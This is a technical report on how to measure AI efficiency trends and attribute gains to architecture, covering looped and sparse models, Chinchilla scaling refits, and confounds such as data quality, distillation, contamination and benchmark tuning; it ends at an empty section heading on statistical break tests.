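Looped models, which run the same block of parameters several times, can look much more efficient per parameter than per operation. *Intelligence per Iteration* (Kolawole, Busoye and colleagues, 2026) cites a looped language model that matches ordinary models up to three times its size, so its capability density would be up to three times as high. But each pass through the block uses the same energy, so 64 passes use 64 times as much as one. If a looped model needs three passes to match a model three times larger, it saves memory but hardly any operations.

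Sparse attention relates each new token to only some of the earlier ones, which leaves the parameter count and the estimate of two operations per parameter per token unchanged. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that one simple version reaches the same accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources. This saving would not change capability density, but measurements of the energy used for long answers should show a large gain.

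| Measure | What else changes it | When a new architecture would show |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per solved task | Reasoning length, output limit | If it saves operations that the formula counts |
| Price per token | Margins, subsidies, hardware, batching | If providers pass on the saving |
| Price per task | All of these, plus reasoning length and output limit | If providers pass on the saving and answers don't grow to offset it |
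| Accuracy per watt | Hardware, batching | If it raises accuracy or lowers power, but not if it only saves time |
| Energy per correct answer | Hardware, precision, batching, reasoning length, output limit | If it saves energy and the test setup stays the same |

Prices are the least reliable of these for detecting a change in architecture, because they can change when the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3's price fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens in September 2022 with no change in its benchmark score. Providers also give some models away as promotions. Gundlach and colleagues excluded every price of zero for this reason, but they could not do the same for partial discounts.

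For open models, researchers can avoid most of these problems by measuring the energy use of old and new models on the same machine with the same serving software. The choice of machine matters little for comparing models, since Yang and Armour found almost identical energy rankings (correlation 0.99) when they ran the same models on four hardware platforms. The output limit matters more. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four reasoning models on the 2026 AIME, but it came first at the highest limit they tried. An efficiency trend for reasoning models therefore needs either the same output limit for every model or a curve of score against energy for each one.

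## Data, distillation and benchmark tuning as rival explanations

Even a carefully measured efficiency gain can come from an old architecture if developers train it for longer, use better text, train it to imitate a stronger model or tune it for the benchmarks. Gaps in the public data can also produce an apparent gain when no model has improved.

### Longer training

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute and had nearly the same architecture. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and was trained on about four times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Capability per parameter therefore rose more than fourfold, mostly because DeepMind used the same compute to train a smaller model on more text.

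This work led to the rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per parameter give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the rule holds up when the original analysis is perturbed in various ways. But the rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run. GPT-3 and Gopher had one or two tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.1-8B had nearly 1,900.

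The scaling law gives an idea of how much density this adds. Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and compare it with reference models trained on 1 trillion, as in the Tsinghua method. The effective size is the N_eff that gives both the same loss:

A/N_eff^α + B/(10^12)^β = A/(8 × 10^9)^α + B/(15 × 10^12)^β

The constant E cancels out, but the answer depends heavily on the other constants, for which there are three sets of values. Hoffmann and colleagues printed one set, and a more precise version of it is in their paper's source file. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues produced the third in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitting the formula. The first two sets have A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, and the refit has A = 482.01 and B = 2,085.43.

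| Constants | α | β | Size term, 8 billion | Data term, 15 trillion | Data term, 1 trillion | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.179 | 82 billion | 10 |
| Before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.178 | 0.072 | 0.157 | 53 billion | 6.6 |
| Refit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.085 | 23 billion | 2.9 |

With the refit, for example, the reference model's size term must equal 0.173 + 0.032 − 0.085 = 0.120, which gives a size of (482.01/0.120)^(1/0.3478), or about 23 billion parameters.

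The refit is the most credible of the three. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. They also found that rounding β made the fit much worse. The refit implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. Under the refit, an ordinary design trained for a long time on ordinary text would have a density of about 3. The record density the Tsinghua group measured in 2024 was also about 3, although the group used a different reference curve.

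Even the refit has to be extrapolated far beyond its data, since the original runs used at most 500 billion tokens. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several sets of training runs. In one of them, the formula's errors were about 2.6 times as large when extrapolating to more data as within the fitted range.

Longer training can't keep density growing for long. Under the refit, an 8-billion-parameter model would never exceed 56 billion effective parameters, however many tokens it was trained on. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Starting from 1 trillion tokens, that growth would raise the density of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 54% in the first year and by less in later years, compared with the 11-fold rise every year under the Densing Law.

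The same arithmetic changes how much longer training can explain of the gain from Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-8B, which tie on the ECI after nearly equal amounts of training compute. The refit implies that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a 15-billion-parameter model trained on Llama 2's 2 trillion. Longer training would then explain only a 1.9-fold gain per parameter out of nearly ninefold, leaving a factor of 4.6 for everything else. With the constants as printed, longer training would explain a 3.8-fold gain. The content of the extra tokens may have mattered more than their number.

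Training beyond the compute optimum makes a recipe look better per parameter but worse per FLOP. By the refit, a 34-billion-parameter model could reach the same loss as the 8-billion-parameter one after only 0.64 trillion tokens, with 5.5 times less compute. Below the optimum, where GPT-3 and Gopher were, more tokens per parameter improve both measures. Analysts can remove most of the bias by comparing the model under study with reference models trained on the same number of tokens. If a jump in density then disappears, longer training was the cause.

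### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from training data. His main example is Qwen3, whose architecture and training set-up he considers practically identical to Llama 2's. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, and he attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Such text teaches the tested skills faster, so a model needs fewer parameters and less compute to reach a given score.

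Millidge also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and he thinks architecture has started to matter more than it did between 2022 and 2024. To test the explanation, he proposes training an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute each time.

An essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment much like this. The experimenters chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the much larger and more heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models from scratch on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.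 The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

Together, the newest recipe and the newest data improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is hardly more than the data achieved alone, and well below the 44-fold expected if the two savings were independent. The essay describes the two effects as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add independently in scores can still overlap in compute savings, and this overlap makes it hard to assign the recipe and the data fixed shares.

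The experiment is also very small, and its largest runs used about 1/70,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-8B. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity to spare, so data quality may matter less for larger ones. Strict filtering could also leave too little text for a long training run. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes code, legal opinions and research papers, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

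In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes divides the credit more evenly. His test case is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips. By these estimates, data is the largest factor but accounts for a little under half of the non-hardware gain on a log scale.

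One of Byrnes's critics replied that he had left out dozens of algorithmic improvements, and offered Gopher as a counterexample. Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with roughly a tenth of the compute and without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training collection held about 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes for the other two families, so the example might equally show the value of data. Neither could separate the two explanations, because DeepMind had changed both the algorithms and the data.

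Other commenters disagreed about which gains to credit to data and which to algorithms. Better algorithms produce better synthetic text, and an automatic filter selected the web pages used to train nanochat. The distinction hardly matters to anyone looking for a new architecture, since a developer can generate synthetic text and filter web pages with an old one.

Better data raises both capability per parameter and capability per unit of compute, so comparing the two metrics doesn't show whether data caused a gain. Analysts can test this by training an old recipe on the new data, if the data is public. If it isn't, they can measure loss on a fixed collection of text. Byrnes expects better training data to reduce that loss only slightly, so a large gain on benchmarks with little change in loss would suggest that the gain came from data or post-training.

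### Distillation and synthetic data

A model can learn more per token from a stronger model's outputs than from web text. Training on such outputs, called distillation, can therefore raise capability per parameter, although the Tsinghua group found an increase in only one of five shrunken models. Distillation has a larger effect on measured capability per unit of compute because analysts usually count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher.

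According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT looks about 33 times as efficient as BERT if the teacher's training is ignored, but training both models took 103% of BERT's compute and produced a slightly weaker model. A distilled model's true efficiency depends on how many students share the teacher's training compute. If ten such students had shared BERT, each would have accounted for 13% of BERT's compute, which is still nearly an eightfold saving.

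Synthetic data raises the same accounting problem. Suppose a dense model with 400 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the entire training run of Llama 3.1-8B. A 6ND estimate for the model trained on that text includes none of this compute. Erdil listed distillation and synthetic data among the reasons frontier models shrank after GPT-4, and thought it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic had distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

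Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the question. MIRI's Aaron Scher includes distilled models in his estimate of catch-up progress because followers do learn from existing models and will continue to unless someone denies them access. Estimates of frontier progress have to include the teacher's compute. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute, but as Anson Ho points out in his review for Epoch AI, it doesn't make higher capabilities achievable with the same 10^25 FLOP.

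Distillation could produce a steady trend in capability per parameter, not just a single jump. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that once every developer distils, small models should improve only as fast as the large ones they copy. Byrnes replied that this is enough to sustain a trend. If one developer distils an older Claude model into 100 billion parameters, another might get the same benchmark scores with 40 billion by distilling a newer Claude model, because the newer model is a better teacher.

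Byrnes seems right about this, and it makes density measurements harder to interpret. Large models improve partly because developers spend more compute on them. Distillation passes that improvement on to small models, where it looks like an efficiency gain. Density could therefore keep rising for years without any improvement in methods, as long as the large teacher models kept growing.

The obvious correction is to add a share of the teacher's compute, or that of the model that generated the data, to each student's total. Outsiders rarely have the figures to do this, but they can at least repeat the analysis without models known to be distilled. Developers can train the same student without a teacher for comparison.

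### Contamination and preparation for the test

Training text sometimes contains the questions that analysts later use to test models. Developers try to remove exact copies, but the usual filters look for matching strings of words and miss questions with the same content in a different form.

*soft contamination* looked for such near-copies in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. It searched 1% of the main training text and all of the later fine-tuning data, using an AI model to judge the closest matches. It found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, one of the benchmarks behind the Densing Law, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. One fine-tuning dataset contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results.

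To see how much this matters, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and rose just as much on the half they had left out. On a similar benchmark built from detective puzzles, it stayed at about 28%. The model had improved at MuSR but apparently not at reasoning in general. A gain about as large as the one on MuSR, from 60% to 80%, would double a model's effective size on the invented curve in the worked example of density.

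The results varied between benchmarks. Fine-tuning on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles brought no gain, while fine-tuning on rewritten MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning. The fine-tuning data also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the improvement could come from distillation. The experiments show that near-copies can greatly inflate scores, but not how much they have inflated the scores of any released model.

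A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. From late 2023, several developers included question-and-answer data in their main training runs or, as with Llama 3, chose their mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating.

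One study compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, which would normally count as software progress. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

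Two further experiments support this reading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only the older models the practice material, and recreated a gap of about the same size. They also found that the newer models had no lead on HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, in the usual format, but gained one about as large as on MMLU when the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The lead seems to come from being better at that format rather than from having memorised the answers.

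This is the strongest evidence that a rise in measured efficiency can come from something other than architecture. The older designs caught up after a small amount of extra training, so any advantage on these tests did not require a new design. The newer models may still have learned something useful. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems probably teach some mathematics, so that training may have removed a real difference in skill along with a superficial one.

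According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the check's results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which practice material the analyst picks. The official material for MMLU is a poor match because it mostly exercises reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. For specialised fields such as clinical decisions, experts would have to write the material, which would be expensive. The paper proposes a version of the check that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no separate training set.

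Contamination and preparation raise both efficiency metrics, and more so for later models, because the benchmark has been public for longer when they are trained. A newer benchmark can also make older models look worse if it tests tasks their developers didn't prepare for. Scher acknowledges that the index he used gives a lot of weight to tasks that involve software tools, which almost nobody trained models for two years earlier. Fresh questions can expose memorised answers, but to find out whether newer models are just more used to the task, researchers have to give old and new models the same practice or test them on a related, less familiar benchmark.

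### Which models get into the data

Analysts can calculate efficiency only for models whose size or compute they know or can estimate. Developers differ so much in efficiency that a change in which of them disclose these figures can shift the trend. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of models from two developers, one of which uses compute four times as efficiently as the other. If the less efficient developer stops publishing its figures, the geometric mean of efficiency doubles, although no model has improved. If the more efficient one stops, the mean halves. The gaps between developers that Mertens and colleagues measured are large enough to make this effect substantial.

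Missing models can also make a trend look too steep, as o1's absence probably did in Scher's data. His line for a score of 5 has the same problem because it starts with GPT-4, which was far more powerful than that score required. GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed that score more than three months earlier, but Scher had no compute estimate for it. One of his critics, however, expected the absence of closed models to make progress look slower overall than it was.

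The direction of errors in the compute estimates is easier to predict. A method that tracks the least compute used to reach a given score will tend to pick out models whose compute estimates are too low. An early version of Scher's analysis showed a 200-fold annual reduction in compute because of a couple of mistaken entries, which he later corrected.

Missing data affects both efficiency metrics, since outsiders must infer the parameter counts of most closed models as well as their compute. An analyst can check an apparent trend break by following the same developers through the whole period, leaving out one model at a time, and filling in the missing figures with high and low guesses. A break that appears only under some of the guesses is weak evidence of a change in technology.

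### Fast progress without distilled models

*Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models from its main estimate of software progress, which is 6-fold a year. Including them lowers the estimate to about 5-fold. If distillation accounted for most of the progress, the rate should be considerably slower without them. Results like this are why Ho, who thinks better data explains much of the progress, isn't fully convinced that the numbers fit that explanation.

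A weakness of the reply, which Scher also mentions, is that public information often doesn't reveal whether a model is distilled. Removing only the acknowledged cases could leave the trend unchanged even if distillation were causing it. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, one of the better pieces of evidence for fast progress, has the same problem, since gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model.

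The 2.7-fold annual reduction in the 2024 scaling-law study is harder to attribute to distillation or benchmark tuning. The study measured loss, which benchmark tuning could hardly have affected, and most of its models came out before chatbots could supply much training text. Whitfill's objection still applies, but distillation and benchmark tuning probably don't account for all of the historical trend.

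But even if these confounds don't explain the whole trend, they can produce a false break in it by becoming stronger. If several developers adopt synthetic data in the same year, or start preparing for the same new benchmark, their models will beat a baseline fitted to earlier models. The table gives the direction of each bias and the most useful check for it.

| Confound | Capability per parameter | Capability per unit of training compute | Check |
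|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Up | Down beyond about 20 tokens per parameter, up before that | Give the reference models the same number of tokens |
| Better data | Up | Up | Train an old recipe on the new data |
| Synthetic data | Up | Up, especially if the compute used to write it goes uncounted | Add that compute |
| Distillation | Usually up | Up if the teacher's compute goes uncounted | Add the teacher's compute, or repeat the analysis without distilled models |
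| Contamination | Up | Up | Write new questions and search the training data for near-copies |
| Preparation for benchmarks | Up | Up | Fine-tune all models on the same practice material before testing |
| Selective disclosure | Up or down | Up or down | Follow the same developers throughout and vary the missing figures |

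## Attributing a gain to architecture

To credit a gain to an architecture, researchers have to train it and an older design under the same conditions and show that the new one performs better. Comparing released models can't show this, because developers use different data, and even one developer's models vary widely in efficiency.

### What a fair comparison requires

Both designs need the same training text, the same compute and equally careful tuning. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

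*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters. It compares the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the older network that the transformer began to replace in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Older LSTM recipes use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Turning dropout off reduced a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted scaling curve, that is equivalent to about eight times as much compute, more than the transformer's entire advantage at small scale.

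Researchers who propose a new design have more reason to tune it well than to tune the designs they compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing an improvement reported significantly larger gains than later papers that tested it alongside other methods.

The comparison also has to cover several scales. Suppose each design's best loss at training compute C follows

L = E + A × C^(−α)

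where A and α now describe the whole design. If the old design has constants A₁ and α₁ and the new one A₂ and α₂, the old design needs G times as much compute to match the new one, where

G = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the new design reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and one careful experiment is enough to measure it. If the new design has the larger exponent, that factor grows with compute. A test at a single scale can't distinguish these cases.

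### Most changes save little compute

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. They adjusted the learning rate each time and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older component | Newer component | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each sublayer | Normalisation before it | 1.87× |
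| Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW optimiser | 1.87× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05× |

The savings from individual components don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to recreate something close to the 2017 transformer, the individual results implied a 3.4-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.3-fold. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. The 1.3-fold figure comes from comparing fitted lines, and comparing individual training curves instead gives 2.7-fold.

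Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten at this scale. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain estimated in the 2024 scaling-law study unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the largest transformer. They used the same dataset for both and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The curves for the modern and 2017-style transformers were nearly parallel, so the later refinements seem to have shifted the scaling curve without changing its slope much.

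Extending the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for the 2025 frontier, gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. They attribute a factor of 846 to the switch to transformers and a factor of nearly 10 to a better balance between parameters and data. These two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the total on a log scale. The rest comes from the small refinements and a twofold allowance for mixture-of-experts models, which they took from other studies.

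Only one of the two large changes, the transformer, is an architecture. The other is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but the Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using the constants published in the Chinchilla paper. With the more credible refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain from the correction is about 4.8-fold. The total gain would stay the same, but about twice as much of it would be attributed to the transformer.

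The main objection is that these figures rely on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the frontier, and that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. Even the 26-fold figure depends on extending the LSTM's curve, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer at 3 × 10^16. To match a modern transformer at the 2025 frontier, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run.

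Small errors in the slope have a large effect over such distances. In a revised version of the paper, the small-scale advantage rose from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold, while the estimated total for 2023 fell from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

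The evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs is fairly good, and an earlier study of speech models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found the same. The size of the advantage at the frontier is much less certain, because nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale and a better training recipe could reduce the gap.

### Rising efficiency without new inventions

A gain that depends on scale can make software appear to improve every year when only spending has changed. The revised paper gives exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39.

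Suppose a developer trains the same transformer design every year, starting at a scale where it is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. Compute grows fourfold a year for three years, then 1.5-fold a year for two, then stops growing.

| Year | Compute relative to year 0 | Efficiency relative to an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× |
| 1 | 4 | 170× |
| 2 | 16 | 290× |
| 3 | 64 | 500× |
| 4 | 96 | 590× |
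| 5 | 144 | 690× |
| 6 | 144 | 690× |

Measured efficiency rises about 70% a year, then 17% a year, then not at all. Researchers had no new ideas even in the first three years, so a forecaster who concluded from the slowdown that they had run out would be wrong. If the developer increased compute tenfold in one year, measured efficiency would rise 2.4-fold, and a forecaster could mistake that for a breakthrough.

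The result also depends on the reference design. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary dense transformers. An analyst looking for a new architecture should therefore use a recent design as the reference and check whether compute growth changed at the same time as efficiency. Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed loss also avoids the problem, because a given design's saving at that loss doesn't change.

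Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the original estimates to work out what would have happened without compute growth. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to transformers, so progress after that switch would have been much slower.

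If compute growth slowed now, measured progress at the frontier would probably slow too, though it's unclear by how much. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at only 10^20, both well above the twofold allowance. Some of today's gains may therefore depend on continued scaling. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain. It considers better data a more likely cause.

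### Looped language models

Looped models, which reuse the same layers, are a useful test case because they separate parameters from compute.

The best-known examples are the two Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Both run their layers four times per token and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they match ordinary models two to three times their size. The smaller Ouro model scored 71.0% on BBH, about the same as Qwen3-4B, and 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where Qwen3-4B scored 59.6%. It scored lower than Qwen3-4B on MMLU, at 67.4% against 73.2%.

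These comparisons don't show how much looping contributed. The smaller Ouro model took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, counting every pass. Qwen3-4B took more than twice as much compute, while Google's Gemma 3 4B, which Ouro beat on most tests, took just over a quarter as much. Looping therefore looks efficient or wasteful depending on the model it is compared with. The training data also differed, and Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics, code and worked answers.

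According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the larger Ouro model uses 2.63 times as many operations per token at inference as Qwen3-4B, despite having fewer parameters.

Several studies from 2026 make more controlled comparisons. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compares looped and ordinary models trained on the same data. The looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of language benchmarks, close to the 25.4 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But it ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so by a rough count it used twice as many operations per token as the larger model.

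Prairie and colleagues also compared models at equal training compute. With 140 million parameters and 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, the looped model scored 16.2 and the ordinary one 15.0. To use as much compute as the looped model, the ordinary one had to train on more text, over 500 tokens per parameter. An ordinary model with 370 million parameters scored 18.1 with the same compute. Looping therefore helped when the number of parameters was fixed, but training a larger ordinary model was a better use of the compute.

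Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, come closest to the standard set out above. They trained 116 models at six compute budgets, from about 5 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, with the same data and tuning recipe. Each model performed 20 layers of computation per token. The ordinary ones had 20 different layers, while the looped ones had four unshared layers and a smaller block that they ran two, four or eight times. They then fitted a scaling law in which the effective number of parameters is

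N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters used once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. Repeating a block would be as good as adding new blocks if φ were 1, and the extra passes would achieve nothing if φ were 0. The fitted value of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes through a block are worth about 1.9 different blocks.

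By this law, a 410-million-parameter model that loops four times performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. Its capability per parameter is 1.4 times that of an ordinary model, but its capability per unit of training compute is lower. The compute disadvantage persisted in a larger test at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The experiments were too small to show whether looping has a special benefit for reasoning.

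Schwethelm and colleagues also show that loss can fall even when the architecture has not improved. A common shortcut skips part of the training calculation for the earlier passes, saving about 30% of the compute per token. It reduced the loss at every budget, but φ fell to 0.38. The models improved because they could train on more text, while each pass became less useful. Hyperconnections, which carry information between passes in parallel streams, also reduced the loss but raised φ to 0.65, which suggests that the looping design itself improved. Part of that gain might disappear if the ordinary models used hyperconnections too.

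Looping also has diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) found that a law in which the benefit levels off predicted the loss at 16 passes much better than one in which the benefit keeps growing. With more experts, the benefit was larger and lasted for more passes, perhaps because a token can go through different experts on each pass.

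They then trained two mixture-of-experts models with about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. The looped model had 1.3 billion total parameters and the ordinary one 2.9 billion.

| Measure | Looped, 5 passes | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.8 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 27.0 | 39.8 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 46.9 | 50.2 |
| Operations per token | 1.8× | 1× |

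The looped model matched the larger one on reasoning but did much worse on facts. This fits a finding by Zhu and colleagues that looping does not increase how much knowledge a model stores per parameter. The looped model was also trained on only half as much text, which probably contributed to the gap.

If many developers adopted looping, capability per parameter would jump on reasoning tests, factual recall would hardly change, and capability per unit of training compute would stay the same or fall. The jump would happen once and would probably be modest. Even a doubling would equal only three and a half months of growth under the Densing Law.

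### Tiny puzzle solvers

Much larger gains per parameter have come from small networks built for puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most language models at the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower on both.

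The network has two layers but uses them many times. It drafts an answer and then revises it in up to 16 rounds, each equivalent to 42 layers of computation, for a total of up to 672 layers. As with looped language models, the parameter count greatly understates the amount of computation.

On difficult Sudoku puzzles, a version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% after training on about 1,000 examples. Ablations suggest the repetition mattered, since accuracy fell to 73.7% with fewer repeated steps. It fell to 56.5% when training adjusted the network using only the last steps of each round.

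In its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the training method raised accuracy more than the architecture did. An analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, found that training the model to improve its answer over several rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. Using a pair of networks running at different speeds, which seemed to be the model's main novelty, raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0% compared with an ordinary network.

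The Tiny Recursive Model has less than 0.01% of the parameters of the large language models it beat at solving puzzles. The larger models' parameters also support conversation, programming and factual recall, which the smaller model does not attempt. Treating the difference in size as a 10,000-fold gain in density, equal to nearly four years of progress at the Densing Law's rate, ignores those abilities.

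The puzzle solver was also trained specifically for its tests, and its small size may be an advantage only when examples are scarce. On Sudoku, a version with four layers and fewer repetitions scored 79.5%, lower than the two-layer version. Language models, by contrast, train on trillions of tokens, and larger ones generally do better. The method would affect the general trend only if it also improved models on a broad range of tasks, in controlled comparisons at several scales. Looped language models are the closest test so far, and their gains have been far smaller.

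## Statistical tests for a break in the trend

Outsiders can rarely run controlled comparisons between old and new designs. They are more likely to notice that released models seem to be improving faster, and must then decide whether the change is real. The usual approach is to fit a trend to older models, calculate how far new ones could deviate from it by chance, and check whether a trend line with a break fits the whole record better than one without. Most published tests of this kind use capability over time, for which the data are best.

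### Fitting a baseline and predicting the next model

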